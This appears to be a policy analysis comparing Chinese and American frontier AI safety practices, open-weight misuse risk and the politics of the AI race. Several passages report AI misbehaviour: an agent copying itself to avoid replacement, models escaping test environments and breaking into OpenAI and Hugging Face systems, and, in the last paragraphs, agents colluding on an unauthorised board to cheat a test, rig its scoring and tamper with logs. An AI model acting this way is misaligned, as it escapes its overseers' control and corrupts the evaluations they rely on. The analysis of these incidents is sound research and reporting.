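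Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these removals, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

The measures removed about a tenth of the model's score, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which would still allow it to publish a model as dangerous as the best existing one. If Moonshot follows this aim with its next models, however, it will have a standing practice that affects what they can do as well as what they refuse.

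Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi may also be creating internal teams to assess catastrophic risks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг*, a summary of a Reuters investigation. Existing teams are probably small. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each main Chinese company has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm, which would be 1–2% of the staff at a company the size of MiniMax. They run a safety community in China whose students include company employees, but they were also seeking donations to work on this shortage.

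### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It applies only to models whose dangerous capabilities are near the frontier. It is a companion to the Shanghai framework, which has many measures that assume a developer can still monitor users or withdraw a model.

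The paper covers misuse and accidents. Misuse includes attackers stripping out safeguards and flooding the internet with unlabelled AI content. Accidents include honest users weakening a model's safety training when they adapt it, and one flaw in a popular model spreading to many products. The paper leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is reasonable for a comparison of open and closed release, but an agent that resists shutdown is dangerous whether or not its weights are published.

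The thresholds come from the Shanghai framework and cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines give early warning. Developers should set the thresholds lower for an open-weight model, to account for what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights. They should also weigh where people will run the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. No formula is given for combining these judgements, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model.

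They recommend several measures before release:

- Filter hazardous material out of the training data. An attacker can't reactivate a skill the model never learned, though people can still feed it dangerous information later.
- Simulate an attack by retraining the model for harmful purposes and measuring what it can then do.
- Give auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal states.
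- Compare the model with existing tools and closed models to see how much risk its release would add.
- Test again after any important change to the training, the model's abilities as an agent or the method of release.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. The developer can release a green model fully, but a yellow one needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release. The developer can't release a red model until it has been evaluated again.

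The paper uses GLM-5.3 as its example of staged release. But it also says that once the weights are public, safety training is the only safeguard that still applies, and that attackers can often undo it with a few steps of further training. By that reasoning, Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders time but did little to limit what attackers could do afterwards.

The follower's argument also appears in the framework. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if an open model only repeats abilities that people can get cheaply and easily elsewhere, and they say a model well below the frontier needs only simplified evaluation. However, they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy similarly ties its requirements to how a model compares with competing models.

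The framework doesn't bind Z.ai. It recommends measures to developers in general and doesn't specify who at Z.ai would place a model in a zone or whether the company must act on the result, so it doesn't fulfil the promise Z.ai made in Seoul. Outsiders can still check whether the framework has started to influence Z.ai's conduct by seeing whether the company publishes the results of a simulated attack with its next flagship model.

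### Statements, single acts and standing practices

| Date | Step | Rating | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab's framework and tests | Standing practice, but outside the companies | Companies run the tests before release |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's safety report on R1 | Single act | A similar report with each new flagship |
| August 2026 | Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 | Single act | The same treatment for the next flagship |
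| September 2026 | DeepSeek's controls on agents in training | Standing practice | Already routine, but outsiders can't check it |
| October 2026 | ByteDance's data and safety department | Standing unit, mostly for data | Published tests for dangerous capabilities |
| October 2026 | Moonshot's removal of cyber data | Single act, with a stated aim | Similar limits on later models |
| November 2026 | Framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai staff | Statement | Z.ai adopts it and publishes results |
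| December 2026 | DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk | Statement | Evidence that it changed a release |

The table omits Fangcun's assessment because DeepSeek didn't commission it. DeepSeek's control of its agents is the only standing company practice that clearly concerns frontier safety, and it also has an obvious commercial benefit. None of the companies' steps is specifically about biological weapons.

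### What the timing suggests about causes

Public official texts don't explain Z.ai's delay well. Z.ai announced it 18 days before the senior CAC official's warning about frontier models, and a month before TC260 published its third safety framework. TC260's 2024 and 2025 frameworks had not led to any comparable step.

Private pressure fits the dates better. Officials had been holding closed-door talks since June about restricting foreign access to China's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. On 13 August, Cheung and Wang's (2026) *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* described an emerging system in which frontier models would need a security review and the most sensitive ones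 would stay in China. Z.ai announced its tiered access the next day. A company that wanted to keep publishing weights had good reason to show officials that it could do so carefully.

The case for Moonshot is weaker, because it almost certainly decided to remove the cyber data before China's draft rules came out. The draft, which proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities, appeared a week before Moonshot's announcement, but Moonshot had to remove the data before or during training. It might have heard about the plans earlier, though neither Gradient Flow nor CNAS names it among the companies in the talks.

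Rising capability explains why companies acted on cyberattacks when they did. In July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored only 24% on ExploitBench, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A month later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it had tested on that benchmark. But capability does not explain the inaction on biology well. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab found models that outperformed experts on laboratory protocols, yet a year later GLM-5.2 still refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

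Laboratory evidence also seems to have had less effect than real incidents. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen copied itself to another computing environment after learning that it might be replaced. The companies' releases did not visibly change afterward. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 the following month. Kimi K3 also left its test environment around then, but Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that it didn't try to hack anything after getting out. DeepSeek tightened its controls after its own agents misbehaved.

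Chinese companies have had fewer public shocks of this kind. The Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the warning signs were the same as in American laboratories, "in less capable systems". If companies respond mainly to incidents, Chinese companies may do much more once their own agents cause a serious one.

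Foreign customers are a less convincing cause. American companies including DoorDash and Harvey have sent production traffic to Chinese models, according to Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves*, and they might demand evidence of safety. But if foreign customers were the cause, MiniMax should have been among the first to act, since it earns most of its revenue abroad, and it took none of the main steps. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* mentions American threats of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, which may have given the whole industry a reason to look responsible.

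Stock listings are no better an explanation for which developers took safety steps. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in January 2026, but of the two, only Z.ai took a prominent safety step that year, seven months after listing. DeepSeek took one without being listed.

The incidents, the jump in cyber skills and the officials' talks all came in the summer of 2026, so their effects are hard to separate. Biology may soon be a clearer test. The CAC has begun to warn about the combination of AI and biology, according to AI Safety in China. If companies tighten their biological safeguards in 2027 without a serious incident, official pressure will be a more likely cause than their models' growing skill in biology, which had not been enough to make them act before.

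### Movement on the American side

The gap also depends on what American companies do. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and its main American competitors have retreated from similar promises. DeepSeek adopted a condition under which it would keep a model's weights private. The stated commitments of Chinese and American companies have therefore moved closer together, partly because the American companies now promise less.

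American testing and disclosure nevertheless grew. Five American companies published fuller safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Axios observed in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones were tuning open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks. Anthropic's weaker promise is a loss, since outsiders can hold a company to a written pledge, but it didn't mean the company had stopped testing.

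The gap widened in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored on average 1.31 points higher than Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in December 2025, and 1.58 points higher in July. Changes to the index may account for some of the increase. The Institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and before any of the other steps that companies took in 2026. If those steps reflect a lasting change rather than a few isolated decisions, the Chinese companies' scores for risk assessment should rise in the next edition.

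## Claims that China ignores AI safety and how they are used

Americans arguing over AI policy often reduce the gap to the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, quotes a version common in policy and technology circles that ends "so why should we?" Nathan Labenz says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that some policy discussions at a Berkeley conference, including discussions with technical staff from leading AI companies, openly started from this assumption.

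The sentence could be about the government, the scientists, the companies or the models, and its accuracy depends on which.

| Who or what supposedly ignores safety | Accuracy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The government | False | Official frameworks discuss weapons misuse and loss of control, though no binding rule yet requires tests for them |
| Leading scientists | False | Several have warned about loss of control or extinction for years, often to Chinese audiences |
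| The companies | Exaggerated | They publish few tests, but Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all taken some steps since August 2026 |
| The released models | Largely true for misuse | Attackers easily get round their safeguards, though this is also true of some American models |

Tse's evidence of official concern includes a Politburo study session in April 2025, at which Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a national emergency plan that names AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. He adds that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, and that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. The Chinese government clearly regulates AI actively. But Tse's figures don't show how many of those products and standards related to catastrophic risk, and most of the testing China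 requires concerns political content.

Kyle Chan, in *China is scared of AI* (2026), thinks Chinese policymakers worry first about political and social harms, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that create psychological dependence, and unrest. He sees limited signs that they are starting to take large-scale threats more seriously, especially in cybersecurity. He says Chinese companies believe that rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. A company that thinks a danger is distant may act much like one that doesn't care, but it has a reason to change as its models improve.

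### American uses of the China argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed early that conversations about AI regulation changed once China came up, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

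In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This turned a question about whether the tests were worthwhile into one about national power. Transformer criticizes such campaigns, but its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety.

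David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, comes closer to making American rules depend on Chinese conduct. After Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, Sacks said the order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Axios suggests that he was replying to Anthropic's proposal, made five weeks earlier, to let the government block models that failed independent safety tests.

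Investors have used similar arguments to argue for going faster. In Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025), Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz described what he thought Americans should learn from DeepSeek's success. He summed up the message from China's developers, in his own words, as "we sure as hell aren't slowing ourselves down".

Some versions of the argument don't depend on China neglecting safety. Senator Ted Cruz said that beating China should come before regulating AI safety because the winner's values would dominate AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bret Swanson hoped that two new Chinese models would jolt Americans out of their "fashionable AI fears".

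The argument came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable models. President Trump said there was a conspiracy against AI and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

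Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he opposed making regulation a condition for slowing down, and considered China "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Sacks saw China as a reason to avoid new rules, but not as an obstacle to voluntary caution by American companies.

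Altman supported Amodei. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He seems to have meant rivalry among American companies, and he asked for government help with international coordination. OpenAI has also cited competition with China when lobbying Washington. It mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, and gave beating China as one reason to ease copyright restrictions on training data.

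Amodei uses competition with China to argue for chip controls. He thinks American companies can safely slow down only if they stay ahead of China, so he wants to keep their lead as large as possible. This argument depends on China being unwilling to slow down, but not on Chinese companies being more careless than American ones.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* relies much more directly on the safety gap. It says that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers "do neither". One example is CAISI's tests, in which a DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. It calls for more testing, for standards that could justify restrictions on Chinese models, and for measures to "degrade" China's AI developers.

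The article's strongest argument is for more testing. It says that until 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had published assessments only of American systems, so outsiders have had less evidence about Chinese models than they could have had. But "do neither" is too strong, since DeepSeek published a safety report on R1 in *Nature* and Moonshot included safety evaluations in its report on Kimi K2. Weakening Chinese companies might delay dangerous models, but it wouldn't make the next model safer, and a shortage of chips could give the companies another reason to do less safety work.

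### Would American safety rules lose the race?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't.

Even if every Chinese company ignored safety, this conclusion would depend on how much American rules slow American companies and how far ahead America is. Scott Alexander argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the slowdown is too small to matter. The laws he considers require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for mass-casualty capabilities and report dangerous results. Even if later laws also required outside audits and chips that report their location, he thinks the rules would add only about 2% to training costs. With ten times China's computing power, an American company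 could then train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

A fall from 10 to 9.8 would shorten the American lead by roughly two days. This estimate assumes that the tenfold advantage accounts for the whole lead, which Sacks put at six to nine months, and that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of time. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company that skips this kind of safety work gains very little speed.

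Sacks has a good reply, which is that the delay caused by rules can matter much more than the expense. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he warns against "an FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves new medicines, and says that with so small a lead, "every month counts". If officials took three months to approve each model, the delay would use up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. Alexander's 1% estimate includes some delay, but it is for lighter laws than the one Anthropic proposed in June 2026, so it doesn't settle whether the government should be able to block a release.

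While officials review one model, a company can train the next and use its newest models internally. A three-month review would delay revenue and public access, but it would delay research by three months only if the company stopped work while it waited.

Alexander concedes that regulation could hurt America in other ways. He is more worried about laws that make schools, hospitals and small businesses assess every AI system they use for discrimination, because China hopes to win by applying AI faster. He also thinks safety rules might help America in the race, because protecting model weights makes them harder for Chinese spies to steal, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

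Chip exports could reduce America's lead much more than the safety laws Alexander considers. He cites a projection that large sales of advanced chips to China would cut America's advantage in newly added computing power to about twofold. If the total advantage fell that far, a lead of six to nine months would shrink to two or three months on the assumptions above. Alexander points out that Sacks has opposed both safety regulation and strict chip controls. Sacks argues that Chinese companies should depend on American chips instead of developing their own. That could be a good long-term strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts.

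In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams sees such inconsistency as a sign that the race argument is self-serving. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that supports AI regulation. He adds that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and often train their models on the output of American models, a method called distillation. He expects that Chinese companies would slow down if American companies did.

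He is probably right about part of their progress. With fewer new American models to distill, Chinese companies would have to make more discoveries themselves and would probably catch up more slowly. But they have good researchers and could keep improving their models after they caught up, so China would not necessarily stay behind.

China's record is evidence that regulating AI doesn't always make a country fall behind. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules and introduced them without dramatically slowing innovation. Chinese companies can go through official approval and still build models a few months behind the frontier. But the rules mostly cover public services and content, so this record doesn't show how much compulsory tests for biological weapons would slow companies down.

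Under Amodei's version of the argument, America can slow down as long as it stays ahead, but it is hard to decide how large a lead is enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be, nobody gave her a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If so, the China argument would rule out slowing down however large the lead was.

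### Does China care about the same risks?

Some people who reject the claim that China ignores AI safety overstate the opposite case. In mid-2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, titled an item in his newsletter Import AI "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He based this on Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 study, which he thought resembled Western work despite the differences in politics and culture.

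Alex Colville answered him for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. Colville pointed to the official standard for approving public AI services, which lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Companies must update their bank of test questions at least once a month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as harmful to national unity.

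Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Z.ai and DeepSeek praised the government's efforts and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. When asked about Taiwan, Z.ai's model denied that any democratisation had taken place there. Z.ai regularly sends people to international safety meetings, so a company can take part in them while building political control into its products.

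Clark and Colville are mostly describing different institutions. Clark is right that researchers at a leading state-backed laboratory study the same dangers as their Western colleagues, but one laboratory's work doesn't show what China as a whole cares about. Colville is right that the official concept of safety gives political control a high priority. He also found that ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments had helped with the standard, and concluded that they probably understood "safety" there partly in this political sense. That is plausible, but "safety" is a broad word that companies can use for several kinds of work.

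TC260's later frameworks have moved official texts closer to Clark's reading, but the political requirements remain. Colville also points out that some Western researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, some of what Chinese regulators call safety is part of the danger, which a list of shared risks would hide.

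### Chinese suspicion of American safety appeals

Chinese state media claim that Americans talk about safety to hold China back. According to CNA, the Global Times called Amodei's September 2026 appeal a "Cold War playbook" intended to curb China's AI development. China Daily described the support from Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

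The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei asked for both a slower pace and continued limits on chip exports to China. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request to accept a permanent American lead. The Chinese experts quoted in a Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), go further. They think that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the goal of containing China.

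The Chinese and American complaints can both be partly right because they concern different scenarios. If only American companies slowed down, China could catch up, as Johnson fears. If both countries slowed down while chip controls stayed in place, America would probably keep its lead, as Chinese state media fear.

But the dangers can be real even though Amodei has an interest in an American lead, and Chinese officials treat them as real. In the same week, TC260 published its third safety framework, and the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable hacking models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The Global Times itself argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

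Chinese opinion is also less hostile to an AI slowdown than the editorials suggest. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang (2026) finds that people in China's technology and policy communities are sceptical of the idea but don't reject it outright, much like their American counterparts.

American talk of a race makes it harder for people in China who want stronger safeguards to persuade others. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the White House released an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said the plan had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

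## How much the gap matters for global catastrophic risk

American politicians exaggerate the gap, but it could still make a global catastrophe more likely in two separate ways. Someone could misuse a Chinese model to cause mass casualties, or a Chinese developer could lose control of its system. The added risk of misuse depends on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The risk of loss of control depends more on which companies build the most capable systems and how carefully they run them.

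### What an open model gives an attacker

Bengio and colleagues discuss "marginal risk", the danger to society that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an attacker can already get the same help by jailbreaking Grok for $58, an equally capable Chinese model adds little risk. It adds much more if the only other model with that ability is a closed one with strong safeguards.

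Open release also makes it harder to catch attackers. Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the same people had run a Chinese model on their own hardware, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

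The developer can't end this access later, either. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this would stop many casual users, but determined attackers could still find copies. Something similar has happened with ARTEX, free software that lets AI models carry out cyberattacks. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

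### Added exposure in months

Suppose an American company releases the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The model is closed and its safeguards are hard to break. Five months later, a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Without any Chinese release, attackers would have had to wait until 14 months after the American release for another source, perhaps a Western open-weight model or stolen weights.

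The Chinese release adds nine months of exposure, from month 5 to month 14. Defenders have five months of warning between the closed release and the first easy access. The table changes one date at a time.

| Change to the example | Closed model | Chinese open model | Next easy source | Warning, months | Added exposure, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| The Chinese company waits two more weeks | 0 | 5.5 | 14 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
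| The Chinese company waits six more months | 0 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| The closed model comes two months later | 2 | 5 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Another open model comes sooner | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The closed model's safeguards are cheap to break | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The date of the closed model affects only the warning if the other dates stay the same. Those dates might move too, since Chinese companies learn partly from American models. The last row shows that weak American safeguards can make a Chinese release almost irrelevant to misuse, although an attacker would still gain privacy from running an open model.

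One company may achieve little by keeping its model's weights closed. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to be about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so defenders had about four months of warning. If Z.ai alone had kept GLM-5.2 closed, attackers would have had to wait only about six weeks longer, because the weights of Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3 were due by 27 July. If every Chinese company had done the same, the wait would probably have been much longer. OpenAI and Meta have published weights too, but CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

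Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The least cautious developer able to build such a model therefore largely determines when exposure to its risks begins, whatever the average company does.

The added exposure also recurs with each new capability. If attackers get every dangerous capability nine months early, their tools will always be nine months more advanced than they would otherwise be.

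Estimating the risk still requires converting months of exposure into a probability of harm. If easy access to the ability raised the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point a year, nine months of it would add a little under 0.4 points, or about 0.2 points if defenders used the warning to halve the danger. The half point is an invented figure, and nobody has a reliable one.

### How much of this safety work could prevent

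Better refusal training would do little to reduce this exposure, because people who run the weights themselves can bypass any safeguards, however robust, as CAISI notes in its full assessment of GLM-5.2.

A company can change the dates in the table only by delaying the release of the weights, keeping them private or removing the dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, though it may also make the model less useful. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it reported that versions it had retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its threshold for high capability. This kind of test matters more for an open model than another round of refusal training, because the result can lead the company not to publish.

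Some Chinese companies have recently taken steps that would change the dates. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026. If such steps spread to all the leading developers and to biology, most of the added exposure from future Chinese models would disappear, though models that are already public would remain available.

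### Attackers' skill and hardware

A capable open model is of limited use to attackers who lack skill or computing power. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. Hackers preferred DeepSeek's weaker models, which were cheap and had few cyber guardrails.

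Attackers can also rent a model instead of buying hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hosting company may be able to see what its customers are doing, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't check.

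In October 2026, for example, a Chinese-linked espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of them.

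One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. That would have cost roughly $600 at the price DeepSeek set for V4-Pro in May, or about $7,400 after the steepest of its August increases. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important points, and the techniques were familiar. The model let the group attack more organisations at once, but there is no sign that it made a new kind of attack possible.

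The attackers also had alternatives to DeepSeek. ARTEX's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and TeamT5 found Chinese hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says Western models are in high demand but their safeguards take much more effort to bypass. So the campaign is fairly good evidence that weak safeguards make espionage easier, but weak evidence that they make mass casualties likely.

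### What defenders can do with the warning

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the most capable closed systems. In cybersecurity, they can use such a model to find flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers get a similar tool. A four-month lag may be enough for a large bank but not for a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff.

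Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company turned to open models because the guardrails of Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that made this argument for open weights and urged policymakers not to ban them.

This argument is weaker for biological weapons. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and can stockpile protective equipment, but both take a long time to organise. A few months of warning therefore help less against biological weapons, which makes the Chinese companies' neglect of biological testing more worrying than their record on cyberattacks.

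### The case that the gap matters greatly

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the think tank CNAS, argues that policymakers should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyber campaign on its own endangers Americans whether or not a better American model exists. Remler calls it "proxy empowerment" when open weights and weak guardrails give hostile states and armed groups access to cyber, biological and other dangerous capabilities.

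He is right that a lag of a few months doesn't make a dangerous model harmless. But a model's absolute capability shows only how much damage an attacker could do with it. The damage a Chinese release adds also depends on when the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

Remler's most striking evidence is that models refused far fewer harmful biology questions after companies moved to reasoning models. Refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao, and from 34% to below 1% for MiniMax. The rates recovered after public benchmarks revealed the drop. The companies could evidently fix the problem, but they had no routine that caught it before release.

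The evidence about actual biological danger is thinner. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of a virology test on which experts averaged 22.6%, but answering questions is much easier than growing and spreading a virus. Remler notes that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons leave out Chinese models, and he calls the risk "concerning, if uncertain". He goes too far in concluding that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about it, since he also reports high refusal rates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

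Much of *Red Lines* is about how the Chinese state could use AI for war, censorship, surveillance and economic pressure. These may be serious problems for the United States, but better safeguards would do little to reduce them, because China's army can obtain or build models without safeguards. Only the shorter parts on cyberattacks and biology are directly relevant to how much the companies' weak safety work adds to catastrophic risk.

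SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," as quoted by The Next Web. A slightly weaker model that helps everybody can be more dangerous than the best model if the best model refuses harmful requests. According to UK AISI and CAISI, four public closed models had completed the simulated network attack before Kimi K3 did, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one in ten, but anyone with the hardware can run it without a company monitoring its use.

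GLM-5.3 strengthens his argument. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had kept out of general release. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused no offensive task but completed only three of 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The lag may therefore be nearly gone for writing single exploits, but it remains larger for complete attacks.

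People who consider the gap secondary tend to stress what attackers still lack. Webster points out that attackers also need skill, computing power and a motive. That applies well to cyberattacks but is less reassuring about biology, where the main fear is that a model will supply the expertise a small group lacks.

### Leaders, followers and loss of control

There is a good case that the leading companies are the main source of loss-of-control risk. They are the first to train models with new abilities, and they use these models internally before outsiders know what they can do. American companies also have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so they can run more agents at once.

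The known incidents fit this view, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems and no agent from a Chinese developer is known to have done so.

Being behind American companies doesn't make a Chinese company safe, though. If good monitoring prevents a disaster with an American model, the Chinese company will need the same monitoring some months later. If it releases the model's weights, many people will run the model as an agent without any monitoring, although few will have as much computing power as the developer.

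Not all Chinese companies intend to remain followers. According to Colville, Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the company aims to build superintelligence and AI that improves itself. If Chinese companies caught up, they would encounter new dangers as early as American ones. Weak safety work at Chinese companies would then matter as much for loss of control as weak safety work at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

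The most serious publicly known loss-of-control incident happened at a company that does a lot of safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. The company attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

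About 1,200 agents in separate test environments found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

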